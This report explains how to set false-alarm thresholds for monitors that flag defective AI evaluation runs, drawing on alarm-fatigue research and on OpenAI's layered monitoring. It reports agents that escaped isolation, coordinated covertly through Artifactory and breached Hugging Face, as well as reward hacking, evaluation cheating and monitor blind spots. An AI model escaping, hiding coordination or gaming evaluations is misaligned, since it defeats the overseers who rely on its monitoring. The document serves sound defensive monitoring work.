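*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured both responses with an eye tracker. In the study, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched a set of gauges for system failures. Each pilot encountered ten failures. One group had no aid, and the other three each had a different aid that sounded an alert when it detected a failure. The first aid was perfect, the second raised three false alarms and missed one failure, and the third raised one false alarm and missed three failures.

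When the pilots had little else to do, every group detected every failure. The differences appeared when a failure coincided with the inspection of a target:

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | More false alarms | More misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
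| Share of viewing time on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

The third row measures compliance. Pilots whose aid rarely raised a false alarm looked at the gauges within about four seconds of an alert, while those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, nearly as long as pilots who had no alert. Wickens and colleagues estimate that this group then spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real. The fourth row measures reliance. Pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more than unaided pilots did but were no better at detecting failures.

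Detection fell from 92% to 42% with the false-alarm-prone aid, even though most of its alerts were correct and only three were false. But each pilot met only ten failures, not all of them under high workload, so the percentages are based on few events.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley ran a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), which also appeared as a journal article in 2007. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while checking whether a hard-to-read gauge had left its permitted range. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of those 80.

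One of the two faulty aids sounded on all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 normal trials, so it had a d of 100%, an f of 80% and a precision of 56%. The other never raised a false alarm but sounded on only 8 of the 40 failures. Each aid was right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%, and the students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

Dixon and colleagues measured detection with d′, which scores how well people tell failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they report failures. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Students without an aid scored 3.03, those with the miss-prone aid 2.61, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid 2.04. The gap between no aid and the miss-prone aid could be due to chance, but the gap between no aid and the false-alarm-prone aid is too large for that. The false alarms also slowed students, who took 1.9 seconds on average to report a failure, compared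 with 0.8 seconds without an aid.

Someone who ignored the false-alarm-prone aid should have done as well as the unaided group. But its users agreed with 93% of its correct alerts and 35% of its false ones, and they seem to have checked before agreeing. They also tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid did in the seconds before any alert sounded. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users didn't need to monitor for failures while it was silent, but they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seem to reduce only reliance.

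They suggest several reasons. People notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could do more damage to their general opinion of the aid. The false-alarm-prone aid also sounded 72 times, compared with 8 for the miss-prone one, and each alert interrupted the other task. The experiment can't separate the effect of many alerts from the effect of many false ones. This matters for evaluation review because flags can wait in a queue. If interruptions caused most of the harm, reviewers who open the queue when they choose would avoid much of it.

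### The 70% figure

Wickens and Dixon combined such experiments in 2007 to find how accurate an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They measured accuracy by reliability, the share of the aid's verdicts, both alarms and silences, that are correct. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, report that the synthesis covered 22 studies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, report that 16 studies met the synthesis's criteria and supplied 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance.

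Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if the difference could be chance, with 2 and −2 for a few more extreme cases. The straight line they fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

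Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because these lacked a comparable unaided condition, and added three others. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes (the difference between the aided and unaided averages, divided by the standard deviation), because a significance score depends on how many people took part. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave the line

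effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%. That looks like a confirmation, but the interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

The estimate of the break-even point also depends on very little evidence of harm. Only two of the 12 studies contained a comparison in which people did worse with the aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one is the experiment with the mirror-image aids. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, the data contain no break-even point to estimate.

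Onnasch and colleagues tested the 70% figure directly with 65 engineering students in a flight simulation with three tasks. An alarm helped with one task, noticing engine malfunctions, and signalled between 69% and 94% of them, depending on the group. Every group with an alarm detected more malfunctions than the group without one, even the group whose alarm signalled only 69%. But that group looked at the gauges as much as the group without an alarm, so the alarm did not reduce the attention they gave to the gauges. The results support the figure only partially at best, and they apply to misses, not false alarms, because the experiment varied only the number of malfunctions that the alarm failed to signal.

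A third synthesis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, pooled 22 studies of how people behave when they do two or more tasks at once and can follow an alarm, ignore it or check it. As precision rose, people checked alarms less often and more often followed them without checking. The two rates were equal at a precision of about 70%. When there was no alarm, people were as likely to rely on the silence without checking as to check if about 60% of silences were correct.

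Schuler notes that the first crossing is close to Wickens and Dixon's 70% and infers that people check alarms when they should. But the first crossing is the precision at which people change their behaviour, while the 70% is the overall accuracy at which an aid starts to improve performance. Schuler's analysis has no comparison with unaided work, so it can't support or contradict that break-even point. The data on checking come from only three papers for alarms and two for silence. The synthesis also has no curve for dismissing an alarm without looking, the response that would matter most in evaluation review.

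### Overall accuracy misleads when defects are rare

A 70% break-even point for reliability wouldn't be a useful standard for evaluation detectors even if it were well established. Half the trials in the experiment with the mirror-image aids contained a failure, but only 2% of the 2,000 runs are defective. METR's monitor classifies 1,897 of those runs correctly, flagging 35 defective ones and passing 1,862 sound ones. Its reliability is therefore 95%, far above any proposed break-even point, although three quarters of its flags are false.

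Rein and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with Conflict Probe, a program that warns US air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. They wanted to know whether it was accurate enough to appear on the radar controller's main screen. Its reliability depended on which pairs of aircraft they counted. It exceeded the upper end of their interval for the break-even point when they used a generous count of the pairs that the program had rightly ignored, but fell below the lower end when they counted none of them. They recommend counting such pairs only to the extent that the controller learns something from the program's silence.

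The evaluation monitor's accuracy also depends on whether correct rejections are counted. It is 95% with the 1,862 correct rejections included and 25% (35 of 138 cases) without them. An evaluator could therefore report a figure above or below 70% for the same detector on the same set of runs.

Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between the benefit of an aid and either its precision or its false-alarm rate, even though precision seems the natural replacement because it is what a reviewer experiences. Across all the data, aids with higher false-alarm rates tended to give worse results, but removing four influential comparisons reversed the trend, and neither trend was statistically significant.

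### Where people coped with false alarms

Some aids in that analysis improved performance even though most of their alarms were false. The table compares three of them with two aids that worsened performance although most of their alarms were correct. A positive effect means people did better with the aid, and an effect of 0.8 is considered large.

| Aided task | Precision of the alarms | Effect sizes | Other tasks at the same time |
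|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 23% | +1.0, +1.8 | No |
| Artificial detection task | 40% | +0.4, +0.5 | No |
| Baggage screening | 47% | +0.6, +1.2, +2.5 | No |
| Gauge reading while tracking (Dixon and colleagues) | 56% | −2.2, −2.4 | Yes |
| Drone operation | 67% | −0.8, −0.4 | Yes |

The aids with the lowest precision helped, and those with the highest did harm. The difference between the rows is whether people had other work. In the full set, all 19 comparisons in which the aided task was the person's only task favoured the aid, and all nine unfavourable comparisons come from experiments with several tasks. This pattern is only suggestive, because the unfavourable results come from the same research group and use a similar style of task. It does fit the drone experiment, in which nobody missed a failure until the workload rose. Evaluators might therefore expect fewer problems when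 a reviewer only reads flags than when an engineer reads them between other duties.

More false alarms can be worth accepting in exchange for fewer misses, even when people are busy. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible collisions. In the first experiment, the alert system made ten false alarms and ten misses for every 80 aircraft. In the second, they lowered its threshold, and it made 16 false alarms and four misses. The pilots complied less with the second system, as the earlier experiments would predict, but they tracked better and judged possible collisions more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a ratio of four false alarms to one miss can be justified.

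This result conflicts with Dixon and colleagues' less than it may seem to. Lowering the threshold raised f from 29% to 47%, but precision fell only from 78% to 72%, so most alerts were still correct. Dixon and colleagues' aid had an f of 80%. The two thresholds were also used in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Together, the two studies suggest that people tolerate a moderate number of false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but stop doing so somewhere between an f of 47% and 80%, or at some precision below 72%. An evaluation monitor with a precision of 26% is outside the range that either study covered.

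Wickens and Colcombe cite a report that well over half of the alarms from some air traffic control conflict detectors may be false. Rein and colleagues write that controllers generally thought Conflict Probe gave too many false and nuisance alerts. That is an opinion about the alerts and doesn't show whether the controllers responded more slowly or missed real conflicts.

### What is different about reading transcripts

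These experiments resemble evaluation review only loosely. Their participants were mostly students, who decided within seconds and often learned at once whether they had been right. Someone reviewing a transcript can take an hour to read it and may never learn whether their verdict was correct. The sessions also lasted a few hours at most, so they can show distrust of the alarms but not how attention changes over months of the same work.

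Without feedback, a reviewer's bad first impression of a detector could last. If 26% of flags are right, the chance that a reviewer's first ten flags are all false is 0.74^10, or about 5%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, where precision is 8%, the chance rises to 43%. A reviewer who then stops opening flags would not notice if the detector improved.

Reviewers may leave flags unopened for reasons other than fatigue. When a team has 133 flags and time for 33, three quarters go unread however alert the reviewers are. Ignoring some alarms can also be rational. Schuler presents a rule, proposed by Yang, for when someone should check an alarm before deciding. In an example where a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, and checking loses half that amount, it is best to ignore alarms whose precision is below 25%, check those between 25% and 75%, and follow the rest without checking. The lower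 limit is the loss from checking divided by the loss that catching a defect avoids, which is the same threshold used earlier to decide whether reviewing flags was worthwhile.

The reviewer and the evaluator may put different numbers into that rule, because the reviewer spends the hour while the harm from a missed defect falls on whoever relies on the score. If the reviewer's other work counts for more in practice, skipping flags is reasonable for the reviewer even though it harms the evaluator. Participants in one of Schuler's experiments accepted less accurate threat detection so that they could give more attention to a tracking task that also earned them points, so warning them about fatigue would not have addressed the cause.

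Telling reviewers how often flags are right may help a little. Schuler found that participants who knew how likely an alarm was to be correct adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to work it out. The wording also matters, as shown by a Hoffrage and Gigerenzer study that Schuler cites, in which 48 physicians calculated how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. An evaluator could therefore write that about 26 of every 100 flags point to real defects.

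Graded warnings are less certain to help reviewers. Wickens and Colcombe compared a simple alert with one that also had a middle level for doubtful cases. The middle level sped up responses when the tracking task was easy but slowed them when it was hard, and they found no benefit over both experiments. Most of METR's monitors would provide little gradation anyway, because they gave nearly every run the lowest or the highest score.

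An evaluator can measure compliance in its own team by planting defects in the queue and recording the share of planted flags that reviewers open. Comparing that share in the first month and the sixth would show a decline too slow to appear in a laboratory session. The estimate is imprecise when few defects are planted. If reviewers open 15 of 20 planted flags, the 95% Wilson interval for their compliance runs from 53% to 89%.

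### The alert of 27 June 2026

People don't always act on a flag, even after a reviewer has opened and understood it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert from two weeks earlier.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. On 26 June, some of them took control of Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages. They used it to run commands and exchange messages, so their runs no longer measured what a single agent could do. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and recognised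 that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the evaluation.

Neither OpenAI's account of the day nor Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives a reason for that advice. Nothing in OpenAI's account points to alarm fatigue. The staff identified the alert's source correctly and did not ignore the alert or take it for a false alarm. In the terms used here, the detector scored a hit and the responders complied by investigating it.

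The effect that stopping the evaluation would have had is also unclear. Artifactory failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. A second alert the next day led OpenAI to take the compromised copy offline. OpenAI also removed the shared password and blocked the vulnerable routes before cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. From 8 July onwards, agents reached Hugging Face through a different vulnerability. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

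The case gives teams that review flags a reason to record separately whether someone opened each flag, whether they confirmed the defect, and whether anything happened as a result. Losses compound across these steps. If a detector catches 87% of defects (d = 0.87) and people open 90% of its correct flags, recognise the defect in 90% of those and act on 80% of the defects they recognise, only 56% of defects lead to action.

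### Reviewers that don't tire

Evaluators can have a language model review the flags, since it has no other duties and doesn't get bored. If each flag goes to a fresh copy of the model, earlier flags don't affect how it reviews later ones. But the model may still become less reliable within one long transcript. Martin and Roger found that monitors missed far more after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

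Having a model review the flags also costs money. The model has to read the same long transcripts as a person, often several times if the evaluator averages several verdicts, and the cost grows with the false-alarm rate, f. Doubling f from 5% to 10% raises the number of flags on the 2,000 runs from 133 to 231.

A greater difficulty is that the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the detector. The human reviewers in the earlier example passed on 31 real defects and 10 false alarms from the 133 flags, for a precision of 76%. A model whose errors are independent of the detector's might do as well. But if it confirms as many defects and upholds 60% of the false alarms because it finds the same innocent behaviour suspicious as the detector did, it passes on 59 false alarms and precision is only 35%. In both cases, the combined detection probability falls from 0.87 to 0.78, because the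 reviewer can only discard flags and never sees the defects that the detector missed. Tired people make scattered errors, so a second tired person may catch some of the first one's, but a model with a fixed misconception is likely to repeat it on every similar run, which can bias a whole benchmark in one direction.

A good filter changes how people review the flags that remain. Those flags have a precision of 76%, which is above the point at which people in Schuler's synthesis began to follow alarms more often than they checked them. A reviewer who follows the flags without checking them will mark ten honest runs as defective. A reviewer of the original 133 flags would have been less likely to make that mistake, because most of those flags were visibly wrong.

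People also trust an alarm's silence more when the alarm is more reliable. In Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 75% of the malfunctions that the least reliable alarm missed, but 51% of those that the most reliable one missed. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, people become less likely to catch a detector's remaining misses as the detector improves, and a team that adds a model reviewer has more reason to keep reading a random sample of the runs that both models passed.

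## How should an acceptable false-alarm rate be chosen for a given use?

A false-alarm rate of 4% can be reasonable when people check the flags the next morning but too high when each flag wakes someone at night. An evaluator can set a limit on the false-alarm rate f based on the harm done by false alarms and missed detections, the time reviewers have, or the share of flags that must be correct. These limits can differ widely for the same detector, and the intended use determines which one applies.

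The examples below use an imaginary detector whose scores for sound and defective runs follow bell curves of equal width. At f = 5% it catches 87% of defects, like METR's best monitor for reward hacking, but unlike that monitor it can run at any threshold. The prevalence is 2% unless stated otherwise.

### A limit from costs

If the evaluator acts on flags automatically, the best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. Let M again be the loss from a missed defect and F the loss from a false alarm. Lowering the threshold slightly raises d by Δd and f by Δf. For each item, this saves πMΔd in missed defects and adds (1 − π)FΔf in false alarms, so it is worthwhile as long as

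Δd / Δf > ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which normally gets flatter as the threshold falls. The best threshold is where the two sides are equal. The earlier break-even formula compared using a detector with using none, whereas this one compares neighbouring thresholds of the same detector.

The intrusion detector from the 1998 DARPA test illustrates this choice with three settings. The middle setting catches about 2.6 more intrusions a day than the strictest and adds 20 false alarms, or about eight per extra intrusion caught. The loosest setting catches another 2.6 but adds 66 more false alarms, or about 26 per extra intrusion caught. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three if missing an intrusion is between 8 and 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

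For the imaginary detector, the best false-alarm rate depends on the cost ratio as follows:

| Cost of a missed defect | Best f | d | Flags in 2,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 0.26% | 49% | 25 | 79% |
| 10 false alarms | 2.5% | 79% | 81 | 39% |
| 100 false alarms | 13% | 95% | 292 | 13% |

An evaluator who can compare the harm of a missed detection with that of a false alarm only to within a factor of ten can't set the false-alarm rate f to within a factor of five. Setting f by this comparison suits uses in which both harms can be measured in the same unit, such as points of error in a benchmark score or hours of work.

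The precision column is an average over all flags. In the middle row, 39% of flags are right, but a run that only just reaches the threshold has a 9% chance, equal to F/(F + M), of being defective. An evaluator who lowers the threshold until the average precision falls to 9% sets it too low, because most of the added flags are not worth raising.

If a person reliably checks each flag at a cost of r, the evaluator should replace F with r and M with M − r, because a correct flag also requires a review.

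### A limit from review time

When people check the flags, their time is often the tightest constraint. If they can examine K flags from N items, the expected number of flags must not exceed K:

N(πd + (1 − π)f) ≤ K

f ≤ (K/N − πd) / (1 − π)

With 2,000 runs, 120 reviews and d = 0.87, this gives a false-alarm rate of (0.06 − 0.0174)/0.98, or about 4.3%. Roughly 35 of the 120 reviews then go to real defects and 85 to false alarms.

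In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) use a similar rule for monitors that look for misuse of AI agents. They choose the threshold that catches the most misuse while keeping f below a limit, and they suggest adjusting it to the number of false positives people can review. They report detection on their benchmark at an f below 10%.

Their limit applies only to false alarms, but correct flags also take time to read. METR's staff can review roughly 5% of runs, but if 2% of runs are true cases and f is 5%, its best monitor flags 6.6% of runs. To keep total flags within 5% of runs, f would have to be about 3.3%. METR considers its monitors useful where people can review some false positives, but sees significant room for improvement where only a very small number is acceptable.

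The review budget can be too small even for the correct flags. AISI found attempted cheating in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs. In 2,000 such runs, a detector with detection probability d = 0.87 raises about 245 correct flags, but the reviewers can read only 120, so no false-alarm rate f meets the limit. The reviewers could read the flags with the highest scores to find as many defects as possible, or a random sample of flags to estimate how many are correct.

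### A limit from precision

An evaluator can also require that at least a share p of the flags be right. Rearranging the precision formula gives

f ≤ πd(1 − p) / (p(1 − π))

With d = 0.87 and a prevalence of 2%, requiring at least 25% of flags to be correct allows an f of 5.3%, a floor of 50% allows 1.8%, and a floor of 90% allows 0.2%. This rule suits uses where a false flag harms an innocent person, or where reviewers would stop opening flags if most were false. The limit is roughly proportional to prevalence, so at a prevalence of 0.5% the 50% floor allows an f of only 0.44%. An evaluator who is unsure of the prevalence should use the lowest plausible value.

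All these figures use a d of 0.87, but raising the threshold to lower f also lowers d. At f = 1.8%, the imaginary detector catches only 75% of defects and its precision is 46%, slightly below the floor. Precision reaches the 50% floor at an f of about 1.5%, where d is 72%. The limit from review time barely changes, from 4.3% to 4.4%. Evaluators should therefore check the limit against pairs of d and f from the same threshold.

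### Flags that people review in an internal evaluation

For example, a team testing a model before release might be able to read only 120 of its 2,000 transcripts. That limit permits a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, at which the hypothetical detector finds about 34 of the 40 defects and 29% of its flags are correct. If the team instead requires a precision of 50%, the detector raises 58 flags and finds 29 defects.

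The 62 extra flags at the looser threshold contain about five defects, or one per 12 reviews. Reviewing 62 runs picked at random from those the stricter threshold left unflagged would find only about one defect per 176 reviews. The looser threshold is therefore better for finding defects, unless alarm fatigue leads reviewers to open fewer than 85% of its flags when they would open all of the flags at the stricter threshold.

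The team also needs to read some unflagged runs to estimate how many defects the detector misses. Reserving 20 of the 120 reviews for a random sample of these runs lowers the limit on the false-alarm rate f from 4.4% to about 3.4%. For most internal evaluations of this size, 3% to 4% is a sensible starting point, and the team can adjust the rate after seeing how many flags the reviewers confirm.

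### Automatic disqualification from a public leaderboard

A leaderboard operator needs a high precision floor because a wrong disqualification publicly accuses a developer of cheating, and no one reviews the flag before the penalty is applied. Suppose 2% of entries cheat and the operator wants 95% of disqualifications to be right. With d = 0.87, the formula gives an f of 0.09%, but the imaginary detector can't achieve both rates at once. It meets the floor only at an f of about 0.03%, where it catches about a quarter of the cheating entries. By the 3/n rule, confirming that f is no higher than 0.03% would take about 10,000 sound entries without a false alarm, more than a leaderboard is likely to receive.

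The problem gets worse if the detector checks each run separately and one flag disqualifies the whole entry. An entry with 500 sound runs and an f of 0.1% per run has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. To wrongly disqualify no more than one honest entry in a thousand, the operator would need an f of about 0.0002% per run. Requiring at least three flags would reduce the 39% to about 1.4%, but false alarms often cluster in runs of the same task, which would raise the 1.4%.

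Voiding only the flagged runs does much less damage. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and an honest pass rate of 60%, counting flagged runs as failures lowers the score by 0.06 percentage points. An operator could do this automatically and leave disqualification to a person. The penalty should also be based on evidence that others can check, such as a grading script that differs from the original or a replay of the run that reproduces the exploit, so that the developer can contest it.

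### Paging staff during a live run

Suppose a company does 100,000 runs a day and its on-call staff can tolerate five false pages a day. The limit on f is then 5/100,000, or 0.005%, nearly a thousand times lower than in the internal evaluation. Verifying it by the 3/n rule takes about 60,000 sound runs without a false alarm.

At this volume the company can collect the evidence by running the detector without paging anyone. If people check every page it would have sent and find no more than one false page in a day, they can be 95% confident that f is below the limit. Up to eight false pages over three days would support the same conclusion. Both figures assume independent errors, but a single odd task that many agents attempt at once could produce dozens of false pages.

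The company also has to limit which defects trigger a page. At an f of 0.005%, the imaginary detector catches only 13% of defects, but if 2% of runs are defective, it still sends 260 correct pages a day. Reward hacking can wait until morning, so the company should reserve pages for events that someone has to stop at once, such as an agent leaving its isolated environment. If such an escape occurs once in 100,000 runs, there are five false pages for at most one correct page, so precision is at most 17%. Paging is then worthwhile only if missing an escape is more than about six times as bad as answering a page.

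An alert that pages someone also has to arrive early enough for them to act. Pramod and colleagues count a detection only if the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. This window had a median length of ten messages for attacks by a user and two for attacks through a tool's output. For the user attacks, their monitors separated harmful records from benign ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but all of them were poor at flagging the attacks within the window.

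*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for monitors that warn when an agent's run is heading for failure. One simple baseline, which measures how unusual the pattern of actions is, warned of every failed run on three of four benchmarks, but on average its warnings came when only 4% to 8% of the run was left. For paging, d should therefore count only the defects that the detector flags in time.

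### Setting the threshold on sound runs

The false-alarm rate depends only on sound runs, so an evaluator can set the threshold without having any examples of defects. PrefixGuard predicts failure and doesn't check evaluations for defects, but its method of choosing a threshold works for both. The evaluator sets aside n sound runs that played no part in training the detector, and records the highest score that each run reaches. After sorting these scores from lowest to highest, the evaluator places the threshold just above the score in position

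k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 136 sound runs and α = 10%, k is 124, so at most 12 of the runs score above the threshold. A new sound run from the same population then raises a false alarm with a probability of at most 13/137, or 9.5%. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 sound runs, which is 99 for a limit of 1% and 19,999 for the paging limit of 0.005%.

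This guarantee is an average over the sets of runs that the evaluator might have drawn, so the rate for a particular threshold can be higher. On τ²-Bench, Huang and colleagues used 718 successful runs to set each threshold and another 718 to test it. PrefixGuard's average false-alarm rates were between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on how far ahead it had to predict. Chance alone could account for a difference of about three points. The guarantee also fails if later runs differ in kind from those used to set the threshold. For example, a threshold based only on honest successes does not guarantee the false-alarm rate on honest failures.

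A strict limit on false alarms can also keep a detector from raising any alerts. For comparison with PrefixGuard, Huang and colleagues trained 48 simpler detectors that sort the history of a run into one of a limited number of states, each with a fixed risk score. The maximum number of states ranged from 8 to 64. With the limit α at 10%, 25 of the 48 detectors raised no alert on any test run. More successful runs had reached the highest-scoring state than the limit allowed. The method can't separate runs with tied scores, so it set the threshold above the highest score.

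In a related detector, 36 of 301 successful runs (12%) reached the top state, so under a 10% false-alarm limit it never gave a warning. It would have worked for an operator willing to accept a rate of about 12%. These detectors still ranked risky runs fairly well, so they failed because they had few distinct scores together with a fixed limit. PrefixGuard's main monitor, which had almost all distinct scores, caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs at the same nominal limit, depending on the benchmark.

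Monitors that score nearly every run 0 or 10, as most of METR's did, could have the same problem. If 6% of sound runs score 10, an evaluator with a 5% limit on false alarms cannot flag every run that scores 10, and so has no usable threshold. The evaluator can average several verdicts to get finer scores, or flag a random share of the tied runs. In the case with 12% of successful runs in the top state, flagging five out of every six runs that reach it would lower f to 10% and keep five sixths of the detections.

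Whichever remedy they choose, evaluators should also test the detector on runs with known defects before using it. A detector that never raises an alert has a false-alarm rate of zero, so it would look perfect if tested only on sound runs.

### Several stages of review

If one detector can't meet the limit, an evaluator can pass its flags to a second one and act only when both agree. Suppose the first stage has d = 0.95 and f = 0.10, and the second has d = 0.90 and f = 0.05. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

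d = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

f = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

On 2,000 runs, the first stage flags 38 defective runs and 196 sound ones. The second stage checks only those 234 and flags about 34 defective and 10 sound runs, for a precision of 78%. The hypothetical single detector reaches the same detection probability only at a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%.

In practice, the two stages' errors are often not independent. If the second stage also flags half of the first stage's false alarms instead of 5%, the combined f is 5% and precision drops to 26%. The evaluator therefore has to measure the second stage's false-alarm rate on runs that the first stage has flagged, since the rate on ordinary runs can be much lower.

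When detectors run in sequence, the first stage should have a low threshold because later stages can't recover what it misses, but it should flag no more cases than the second stage can review. How people use the final flags determines the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, f, for the whole sequence.

Acting on a flag from either detector instead increases both d and f. With the same two detectors and independent errors, d rises to 0.995 and f to 0.145. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes protection closer to this, in which isolation, monitoring and other safeguards each have a chance to prevent harm if another fails.

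### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system in which most cases pass through several stages before anyone receives an alert. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, describes its four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers search the model's internal activations for worrying patterns |
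| 1: reviewer | A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2: investigator | An agent reads the full history and can run code to reconstruct what happened |
| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person |

OpenAI set the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms, which is consistent with the arithmetic for a first stage. Layer 3 can also correct errors that the earlier layers share, because it uses network logs, which come from outside the transcript. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight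 to layer 1. The probes therefore can't miss defects in that traffic, but the more expensive reviewer has to read all of it.

The system also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag to layer 1, because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes catch 95% of cases, the sample raises the share that reaches layer 1 only to 95.25%, so it is mainly useful for measuring what the probes miss. If the probes leave 90,000 items unflagged, three confirmed defects in the sample would imply that the probes missed about 60, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 175. That estimate would leave out any defects that layer 1 also fails to recognise.

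Diario TI reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment. In a real case in September, the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These results are encouraging, but they are only two detections, and nobody outside OpenAI has publicly validated the replay. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

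The share of traffic a detector checks also affects d. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the earlier version that OpenAI used until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic the system should have monitored might have escaped review between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems they found. If a detector catches 90% of the defects in the traffic it checks, but checks only 90% of the traffic, d is 81% for the traffic as a whole.

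False alarms still restrict when OpenAI pages people. Alerts from its most advanced training runs can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page them only during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is off. With a 40-hour working week and steady traffic, 76% of alerts would arrive outside working hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismisses the alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the harm from a slow response, but a false alarm at night would then stop legitimate work, which would raise the cost F.

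### Detection first or precision first

Tu and colleagues, who built the benchmark auditor BenchGuard, argue that finding defects should take priority over avoiding false alarms when people review the auditor's findings. A missed defect may lead readers to draw wrong conclusions from a leaderboard, whereas a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm by checking the evidence it cites. BenchGuard therefore keeps even findings that the model assigns a confidence of only 0.3.

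Makers of code-analysis tools, which search programs for possible bugs, often put precision first. The tools rerun whenever someone changes the code, and their warnings reach developers who are busy with something else. If too many warnings are wrong, developers may ignore the correct ones too or turn the tool off. A tool with fewer false alarms can therefore lead to more repairs, even if its detection probability is lower.

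The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different uses. In a benchmark audit, faulty tasks are common, and the audit happens only occasionally, with readers who have set aside time for it. A code-analysis tool issues warnings continually, and bugs in any one code change are rarer. Even if the detectors were equally good, the cost and precision rules would give a higher false-alarm rate f for the audit than for the code-analysis tool.

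Tu and colleagues' evidence that wrong findings are quick to dismiss has limits, however. They sorted 272 findings in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each, which is enough time to group findings but not to verify each one. Benchmark maintainers have to decide whether to change a task, which takes longer. BenchGuard reported 114 likely findings on ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 programming tasks, and the maintainers had confirmed some of them but were still sorting through the rest when Tu and colleagues wrote their paper. Dismissing a false alarm takes far longer still if a reviewer has to spend an hour reading a transcript.

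Putting detection ahead of a low false-alarm rate is therefore the better policy for a one-off audit whose evidence people can check quickly. For transcript monitors, it is safer to set the false-alarm rate according to the review budget. A benchmark audit should also give more weight to precision as repairs make faults rarer.

### Recalibrating, logging silently and switching off

An evaluator should measure the detection probability and false-alarm rate again after changing the detector's model or prompt, the tested model, the tasks or the software that runs the agent. The evaluator should also set a new threshold if runs become longer. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors detected significantly more cases with GPT-5.6 Sol than with two other versions of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI attributes part of the difference to a prompt it had optimised for Sol. Switching the underlying model without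 revising the prompt can therefore lower the detection probability.

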